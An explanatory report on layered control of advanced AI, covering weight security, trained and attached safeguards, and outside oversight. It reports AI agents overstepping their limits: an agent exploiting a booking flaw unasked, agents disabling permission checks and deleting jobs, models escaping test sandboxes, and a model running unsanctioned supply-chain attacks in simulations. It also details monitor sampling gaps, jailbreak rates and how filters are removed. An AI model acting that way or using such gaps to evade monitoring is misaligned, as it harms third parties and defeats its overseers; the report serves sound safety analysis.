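# Layered controls for advanced AI: developer security, built-in constraints, and outside regulation and monitoring

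## What are the three layers of control, and what is each for?

Layered control of advanced AI means using several safeguards, held by different parties, to keep highly capable AI systems from causing serious harm. There are three main layers. First, the company that builds a system protects it from theft and abuse and confines it to the computers assigned to it. Second, the system has built-in limits on what it will do. Third, governments, independent testers and other outsiders set rules for the company and check its work. None of the three is dependable alone, and the argument for having them all is that one may stop what another lets through. That argument is much weaker if the layers aren't really separate, and it isn't obvious that they are.

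The thing being controlled is a model, a program that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer or a command to another program). Today's leading models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. During training, software feeds the model an enormous number of examples and automatically adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training produces a set of files that are very expensive to make but cheap to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and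 alter it.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or work, such as an insurer whose customer-service chat runs on a model it rents. Many models now work as agents, which means that extra software gives them tools, such as a web browser, and they pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to outside systems, so that any damage from a bad decision stays inside it.

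### The three layers

Developer-side security aims to keep a developer's models from being stolen, misused, or acting outside the systems assigned to them. It works on everything around the model, such as servers, staff permissions, customer accounts, and the network connections open to an agent. It includes prevention, detection, and response. Restricting access to the weights prevents theft, activity logs help staff detect an intruder or a suspicious customer, and staff can respond by closing an account or shutting down a machine. The developer can in principle see whatever passes through its own computers, but it can't see what a copy of the model does on someone else's.

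Built-in constraints are the limits that come with the model, and there are two kinds. Trained constraints are part of the model's weights. The most common is a tendency to refuse certain requests, which the developer trains by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Attached safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model and can be switched off without changing it. They are either filters that screen requests and answers or monitors that check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

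A trained constraint needs no operator once training ends. It is present wherever the weights run, until someone retrains them. An attached safeguard works only if the party running the model keeps it on. A refusal depends on the material in front of the model at that moment, so a harmful project may get through in pieces that each look innocent. A monitor that follows one account over weeks has a better chance of catching the pattern. Trained constraints can only prevent harmful use, while attached safeguards can also detect it, though they can do little in response beyond blocking an answer and alerting a human.

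External oversight consists of laws and outside parties, such as regulators and independent testers, that can require, check or stop something. It acts mostly on the company. A regulator can demand documents or impose a fine, and a tester can test the model and report what it does. Outsiders see only what the law entitles them to see or the developer agrees to show them, which is often not much. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models used only inside the companies.

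External oversight, the third layer, is better at detecting and responding to failures than at preventing them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use to stop a failure. They use "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid future ones, and they include a company's checks on itself. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only through a control that someone else operates. For example, a regulator may order a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer's staff have to carry out the order. The third layer therefore depends on the first two for much of its preventive effect.

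### Four threats

The layers make more sense next to the things they are meant to stop.

One risk is theft of the model. Bengio and colleagues say the thieves could range from amateur hackers to nation-states, and note that they would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate company. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft. A more everyday risk is misuse by users, such as a paying customer asking for help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon.

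A model can also cause harm itself, without any human intending it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an Australian press report about a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested the flaw by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but it could not. The stakes were tiny, but security against thieves and criminals would not have helped, because none were involved.

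The last threat is that the developer neglects safety by releasing a model without proper tests or leaving out safeguards that cost money or annoy customers. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

| Threat | Developer-side security | Built-in constraints | External oversight |
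|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Main defence: restricts access to the weights and watches for intruders | Weak: a thief can retrain the weights and run them without the filters | Can set security standards, share intelligence and prosecute |
| Misuse by users | Vets customers and closes accounts | Main defence: the model refuses, and filters block what it does not refuse | Can punish the user and make the developer test its safeguards |
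| Harmful action by the model itself | Sandboxes, narrow permissions, shutdown | Training against harmful behaviour, monitors on what the model does | Independent tests before release, incident reports afterwards |
| Neglect by the developer | None: the negligent party runs it | Little: the same party builds it | Main defence: legal duties, inspection, penalties |

Neglect, in the bottom row, is the only threat that leaves just external oversight as protection. The developer is responsible for the other two layers, and a careless developer is likely to be careless about both. With the other threats, if one layer fails, at least one other still offers some protection.

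### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth is the practice of using several safeguards so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. The term came to AI from the military by way of nuclear engineering. In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock starts with the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would still face others behind it. Those in charge of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a second backup shutdown system that would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators. The earliest use of the phrase "defense in depth" that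 Wellock finds is from Hanford in 1958. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

Engineers use "defense in depth" in a fairly demanding sense. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) defines the nuclear version as multiple, redundant and independent layers, using a ship as an example. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however well that one is made. Using different types of engine lowers the risk further, presumably because a problem that stops a diesel may not stop a steam turbine. The review also found that documents from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used the term inconsistently over half a century, with each author adapting it to the purpose at hand. AI companies that use the term may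 also be adapting it to their own purposes.

People usually picture layered controls as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, an image from James Reason, who studied organisational accidents. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, each slice is a barrier between a hazard and a victim, with holes that open and close at random. Harm follows when the holes line up. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Reason divided the holes into active failures, which are errors or violations by people at the front line, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design.

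The Swiss cheese model came out of the study of accidents and emphasizes chance over deliberate action. It therefore suits hospitals better than AI, where two of the four threats involve someone looking for the holes, and a capable agent may also find them in the course of its task. The model is also less reassuring when the slices aren't independent, because one flaw can then open holes in several at once.

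AI developers have adopted the idea anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the second update to that year's *International AI Safety Report* that developers were combining safeguards in training, in the finished product and in monitoring after release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each recently released models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone develop a biological weapon. Each company had responded by combining tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

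The 2026 report has its own Swiss cheese diagram and extends defence in depth well beyond AI companies. It compares this approach to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but work much better in combination. For a biological attack, the additional layers include controls on the materials an attacker would need to buy. Bengio and colleagues add that layering helps against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but perhaps much less against slow social effects such as lost jobs.

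### Other ways to divide the field

Neither the number of layers nor the choice of these three is official. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research centre GovAI in August 2026, sorts five practices into model, deployment and governance levels. The model level includes filtering the training data and later safety training, while the deployment level includes monitoring and access control. Tests before release belong to the governance level because they inform the decision to release and its conditions. Securing the weights has no level of its own because the paper covers extreme misuse by non-state actors.

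The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers model-level and system-level measures in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) but leaves out organisational security and risk governance, which it treats as separate. METR, an independent evaluator, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and also lists security of the model weights separately from measures on the model's use. Lu and Bengio distinguish model-level from system-level safety and treat governance as support for them. They add that what counts as "the system" is relative, because an agent with its own guardrails can be one component of a larger system that also needs guardrails.

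Most of these schemes sort safeguards by where they act. The three layers sort them mainly by who is in charge, which makes it easier to ask what remains when one party fails or drops out. This leaves one case that is hard to classify. A filter that runs on the developer's servers, with staff watching its alerts, could also count as developer security. It goes under built-in constraints because its job is to limit what the model does. But a thief can take the weights without the filter, and in that respect the filter is more like the lock on the server room than a trained refusal.

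### One model, five stages

When a developer trains a new frontier model, security is nearly all the protection there is for the first weeks or months. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse requests, though the developer may have kept some dangerous material out of the training data. Outsiders may have set rules for how the company should behave, but they generally learn little about a model at this point.

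The company's own engineers then start using the model, often before any customer does. The trained constraints are in place by then, but the attached safeguards are active only if the company chose to turn them on for its own staff. Security has to account for users who are insiders with legitimate reasons for access, and there is little external oversight.

Testing overlaps with this. Testers may deliberately remove safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. Lu and Bengio describe tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with the provider's cybersecurity filters off and internet access on. If there is a sandbox, it provides most of the protection during testing, and models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. Independent testers may also get their first access to the model at this stage.

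The layers are most complete when customers pay for access to a model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can vet customers, filter traffic, close accounts and fix a flaw for everyone at once, and outsiders can try the product themselves. Deployers may or may not add their own filters. Some developers also sell customers the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and a customer could use this to weaken the trained constraints.

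Finally, the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight. Security can no longer keep the weights private, and anyone who downloads them can leave out the attached safeguards. The trained constraints come with the weights, but anyone with the skill and motive can train them away. Regulators can still pursue people who do harm with the model. Hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but neither they nor regulators can recall the copies people have already made.

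## How well can developers secure their models?

Leading developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their models, but Anthropic has said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the most capable states. Several of the security failures that came to light in 2026 involved people or models that already had some access, and defences against theft do much less to prevent such failures.

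### What there is to protect

A developer has to protect its weights, the research insights behind them, and access to the running model.

The weights are usually the first priority, since a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the computing power to run a stolen model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture (the design of the network), but may be able to work it out from the weights. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed weight theft as of late 2025, presumably because they used a narrower definition.

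The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps the defender because a copy is slow to move and fairly hard to hide. Developers can also restrict access to the weights, since most people who work with them only need to run the model and can do that through a program without getting access to the file.

Research insights are the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They can be hard to secure because one researcher may be able to explain a technique to another in a single conversation. A rival who learns it can save years of work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

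People usually access a running model through an account or an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to the model. Someone who steals a key doesn't get the weights, and the developer can cancel the key. Until then, the thief can use the model, sometimes with fewer filters than ordinary customers face.

### How the protection works

Developers try to limit how many accounts, including those that programs use, have standing access to model weights. An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop may therefore be unable to reach the weights through that engineer's account. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* also argues for two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. The intruder would then have to deceive or compromise two people.

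An intruder may try to reach the machines that hold a model's weights through a less important internal service that can connect to them. This is harder if each service has to prove its identity before another will respond. Allowlisting lets a machine run only programs that the developer has approved, so the intruder can't simply install a tool to copy the weights.

A thief must then copy the weights out of the developer's network. The developer can block all outbound traffic by default, open only the necessary connections, and cap how much data they carry. At one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to transfer, yet the connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive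 to legitimate work.

Logs of all this activity help staff spot the intruder and, afterwards, work out what the intruder took.

An insider has fewer barriers to overcome than an outside attacker, because they already have a valid account and a legitimate reason to be near the weights. Developers can respond with more of the same controls (fewer people with access, second approvals, and interfaces that don't allow copying), along with background checks and a programme for spotting employees who may be a risk. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major danger but disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some wanted it down to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

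### Five levels of security

RAND tried to match measures like these to the attackers they could stop. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attacker by their resources. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND and the experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 to 5. RAND then sorted the measures into five levels, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5, one for each class of attacker. It put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. Each level also includes all the measures in the levels below it.

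| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the developer adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at once | Standard commercial security tools, multifactor login, access logs | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, reviews by outsiders | No number given |
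| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

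The last column shows defence in depth within a single layer of control. At SL3 and above, RAND wants developers to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or can exploit an unknown software flaw, so a single barrier can't be enough.

Adding layers of defense doesn't stop an attack that bypasses them. RAND warns that better protection against malicious code does nothing about a bribed employee, and that a forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough system. The Swiss cheese model is misleading here because it assumes every attack meets the same layers. The nine categories of attack are more like separate routes to the weights, so each needs its own set of defenses.

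The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and doubted that ordinary products and methods could protect any internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

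The scores are also based on what attackers could do in 2024. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers, especially those with fewer resources. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after two models with strong hacking skills were released in spring 2026, gives one measure of the change. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A developer that reached SL3 in 2024 and has not improved its security since would probably no longer meet SL3, because the criminals it has to stop have better tools.

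### Protecting ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, defined a second set of five security levels, this one for protecting research insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker. They identified 44 attack vectors. The study's participants rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Some involve no attack in the usual sense, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

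A bandwidth cap can't stop a leak that fits in one sentence, so the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, people and computer systems so that few employees know the whole of anything important. At the two lowest levels, this requires little more than ordinary good practice. The third level adds formal document classification and a divided network, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can still manage without changing beyond recognition. The top two levels may require shielded premises, government-standard vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

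The authors expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights restricts everyday work rather than access to one set of files. They leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting. A company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

### What Level 5 would take

The most detailed plan for the top level of weight security (SL5) is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

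The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against this attacker, it proposes an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most dangerous models and run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave sits in a single building. Hardware caps the data that can leave, so that even an undetected attacker can't get the weights out in a useful time. Anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical drives. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the model is much bigger than the outputs people need from it.

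This first version concentrates on the measures that take longest to arrange. Developers need to plan shielding against leaking radio signals before they build a data centre, because it is hard to add afterwards. AI chips need protections that keep working when the computer around them is compromised, and manufacturers have to design these in before production starts. According to the draft, current chips fall short, and a developer that waits until it needs better ones will be too late to influence their design. Vetting people also takes time. The draft sets out five grades of vetting and calls for two people with the highest grade to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area.

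Even then, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that the plan would be enough. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. If long-distance links between sites turn out to be insecure, training one model across several sites may become impractical.

The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own research and uses its most valuable model internally. An air gap suits such a model much better than one sold over the internet. RAND had already concluded that serving customers at SL5 would require new technology. So if any developer reaches SL5 soon, it may do so for its internal models well before the models it sells.

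The other obstacle is competition. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, argues that SL5 would slow a company down so much that it would fall behind its competitors if it were the only one to adopt it. The site adds that a company can't wait to switch to SL5 until the need arises, because getting there probably takes at least a couple of years.

### Where developers stand

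Developers don't publish a verified security level. They publish policies and descriptions of their measures, and outsiders estimate from those.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its security. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard has been in force since May 2025. Anthropic described it then as protecting model weights against non-state attackers through bandwidth controls, two-party authorisation and control over the software on employees' machines. As AI Lab Watch reports, the standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excludes insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights.

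AI Lab Watch considers the exclusion of insiders the most dubious. It may cover many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same access. RAND's reasoning supports this objection, since it treats defences against insiders as defences against anyone who can impersonate one. RAND also includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop. The standard as AI Lab Watch describes it is therefore weaker than SL3 on insiders, despite the similar number.

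Another critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concerns the firms that own the data centres. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard.) Weights on a cloud provider's computers are at most as safe as that provider. The critique argues that Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate spies covered spies at its own cloud providers, whom it probably couldn't resist. Anthropic says it has implemented the standard, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

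Anthropic has since changed the policy. The third version requires protection against insider threats and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown flaws, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Perhaps the company now claims to stop an ordinary disgruntled employee but not a trained spy. The report lists ten controls on the weights, and the public version blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six.

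Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. Another reason it gives is that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate through their outputs.

Other developers have published less. AI Lab Watch, reviewing an earlier set of policies, found OpenAI's "High" security standard too vague to test and thought it resembled SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4 for future models, depending on what a model could do, but these recommendations didn't describe its current security.

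Attack Surface AI puts frontier developers as a group at roughly SL3 in 2026. It notes that Anthropic has some measures closer to SL4, including allowlisting and a bandwidth limit, although the limit is enforced by the network and SL4 calls for hardware. That seems a fair reading of the public evidence, but most of the detail concerns one company. rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. That exercise tested the monitoring, not the security of the model weights. A single rating can also overstate a developer's security, because an attacker needs only one weak point. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls SL3 appropriate for the models available when it was written, because it would stop criminals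 from stealing and publishing them, but holds that real assurance would take SL5.

### Anthropic's spring of 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its access controls and monitoring weren't built for. It was also adding computers faster than a security team of fixed size could cover.

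The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another. It also retired old shared services, tightened its sandboxes and improved its monitoring of individual machines. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

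This is a large commitment, and the measures are the right kind. But Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts lost access or how many exceptions to the traffic block remain, so outsiders can't tell how far the drive moved it up RAND's scale. By the company's own account, the drive also missed tests of its models, especially those run by other organisations.

That same month Anthropic learned of a breach that came through its suppliers. A few contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, then used models unrelated to their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that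 block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors didn't obtain any model weights or customer data, or enter the company's core networks.

Attack Surface AI describes an April breach in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch. This may be the same event, but the public accounts don't confirm it. The newsletter also lists two accidents at Anthropic in March: a misconfigured website system revealed the model's existence early, and the company exposed the source code of its Claude Code product.

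The response to the contractors was quick once it began, but an outside tip prompted it, not an alarm. RAND's framework covers stealing or copying weights, but not misuse of the normal interfaces. No one took the weights, so the incident would not have counted as a failure at any of RAND's levels. A developer could score well on the framework and still let strangers use its best model for two weeks.

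### When the model is the threat

Security teams traditionally worry about break-ins by outsiders and theft by employees. Anthropic now also worries that its own models could hack their way out of its systems, and that attackers could use its models or others to break in. The company drew attention to these dangers after models under test reached real outside systems in the summer of 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as a kind of insider. They expect defences against state attackers to cover much of the danger from such a model, though their draft has no measures specific to it yet. A model trying to send out a copy of itself faces the same blocked connections and bandwidth caps as a human thief.

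A cap on outgoing data can help protect terabytes of model weights, but it won't stop a model from attacking someone else's computers, which may take only a few short commands. Only cutting the connection completely would block those commands, and many useful tasks need the internet. Employers can also vet people and count on their fear of prison, but neither is much help in controlling a model.

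One response is to focus more on limiting what an agent can do and less on predicting what it will do. Anthropic's engineers call this containment, and they use sandboxes and limits on outbound connections to achieve it. They have worked on it more than on any other approach to agent security, and they report that many of their most surprising failures involved containment.

Monitoring also has to be faster. Reviewing logs a day later might catch a thief who copies files slowly, but by then an agent may have finished its work. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a program to its tests that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Its monitoring of everyday internal use is patchier. According to rud.is, the August report describes one monitor that covers all the reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, and another that samples 25% of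 their consequential actions. For other internal traffic involving tools, the second monitor samples 0.2%.

The report describes an incident that monitoring missed. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

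Developers also have more to secure than before. If a developer gives another organisation access to a model with its filters off, the developer's security depends partly on that organisation's network settings. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place on another organisation's systems, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says that its internal security played no part in them, which is true in a narrow sense.

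### How much protection this buys

Good security makes theft expensive, which is probably enough to stop most criminals, but it can't offer the same assurance against a state that keeps trying. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and the chance of a theft rises with repeated attempts. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND thinks the top state groups can run more than 100 standard operations a year, though not all against one target. A successful theft is also permanent, because the developer can't cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen key.

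Even perfect security against theft would do little to prevent misuse by users or harmful action by the model, two of the threats from the first section. Access controls verify who is connecting and limit which machines they can reach and how much data can leave. A paying customer who wants help with fraud passes these checks, and so does an agent that has permission to delete computing jobs and deletes the wrong ones.

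## What can limits built into a model guarantee?

Built-in constraints can't guarantee that a model will never do a particular thing. They make harmful behaviour rarer and misuse harder, but how much varies widely between products. They matter most against misuse by paying customers, which access controls do little to prevent.

### How developers make the limits

Developers can limit a model before training by choosing what it learns from. They can also reward some kinds of answers over others late in training, or put filters around the finished model.

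To filter training data, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and uses a classifier (a program, often a small model, that sorts text into categories) to score each document for dangerous content, such as advanced material on biological weapons. The developer removes documents that score above a cut-off and trains the model on the rest. A newer variant, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filters tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, so the developer can remove a dangerous passage from a textbook and keep the rest. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* calls this an improvement on filtering whole documents. Filtering doesn't rely on the model refusing requests for the missing knowledge, because the model has only what it can piece together from the remaining text.

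After this first stage, the base model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then trains it on written examples of good answers, including refusals. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some developers replace part of the human rating with ratings from a model that compares answers with written principles. Anthropic calls the principles for its Claude models a constitution. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them.

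Training changes how likely each answer is, but it doesn't write a rule into the model. Developers rely on the change carrying over to requests that the training didn't include. Bengio and colleagues point out that human ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and that nobody can specify good behaviour precisely enough for every real use. Unwanted behaviour can also carry over. In research they cite, models that had learned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated topics. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build these models, calls it an open question whether such training is reliable.

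The last kind of limit is a safeguard attached to the model, outside its weights. One classifier checks each request before the model answers, and another checks the answer. If either classifier's score passes a threshold, the system can block the exchange, alert a person or pass the request to a weaker model. With Claude Fable 5, its most capable general release when it came out in June 2026, Anthropic chose to use a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers queries on some topics. Many products also place standing instructions in front of every conversation, but these are outside the weights too and have no effect when someone uses the model without them.

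*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares what it takes to change each kind of limit. It warns that censors could misuse these techniques, but the comparison is just as useful for judging how easily someone could undo a safeguard.

| Limit | In the weights? | Access needed to change it | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, as missing knowledge | The developer's system for the first stage of training | Very high |
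| Training on preferred behaviour | Yes, as a tendency | The weights | Moderate to high |
| Filters, monitors and standing instructions | No | The system that runs the model | Negligible to moderate |

The first row is about redoing the filtering from scratch. Someone who has the weights can also try to teach the missing knowledge back.

Two of Anthropic's products show the difference between the rows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has filters against certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So if Mythos will do something that Fable won't, the difference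 comes from the attached safeguards.

### How well the limits hold

Filtering the training data is the safeguard with the best evidence of surviving deliberate retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without dangerous biological material, then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models using 300 million tokens of specialist text, roughly 200 million words. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered ones, according to O'Brien's summary in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Retraining overcame other safeguards much more easily.

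In the same experiments, a filtered model could still use harmful information that someone supplied in the conversation. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood attackers who combined attack methods. The work came from a non-profit laboratory, a government institute and a university, so it doesn't settle how well filtering would work for a frontier model.

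Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may do more against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That makes sense, since a model can produce an insult from everyday vocabulary, while weapon development takes a lot of specialised knowledge. The filter still has to find that specialised material, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists cost, classification errors, damage to data quality, and the number of languages on the web among the obstacles to filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about filtering as a safeguard, but also identifies the size of the datasets as a problem.

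Training on preferred behaviour is easier to get around. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers could still defeat safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. In one study, members of the public found more than 60,000 successful attacks. The figures cover models released up to July 2025, and success rates had been falling slightly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean about 7% per attempt. A developer that tried each attack once could truthfully report that its model resisted about 93% of them, even though an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

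Trained constraints can also fail when nobody is attacking the model. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave OpenAI's model a cybersecurity test and checked whether it attacked targets outside its assignment. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The testers turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the test measured the trained constraints on their own. Another model simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), and attacked more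 often than two earlier OpenAI models.

The testers chose scenarios likely to provoke attacks, so the figure of nearly a third doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra attacks someone in its cybersecurity work overall. But a trained constraint that fails this often in any plausible setting can't be the only safeguard on an agent with internet access. The comparison with earlier models also suggests that trained constraints don't automatically improve from one generation to the next. Anthropic found a smaller example of this in Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The standing instructions on the company's website improved the results.

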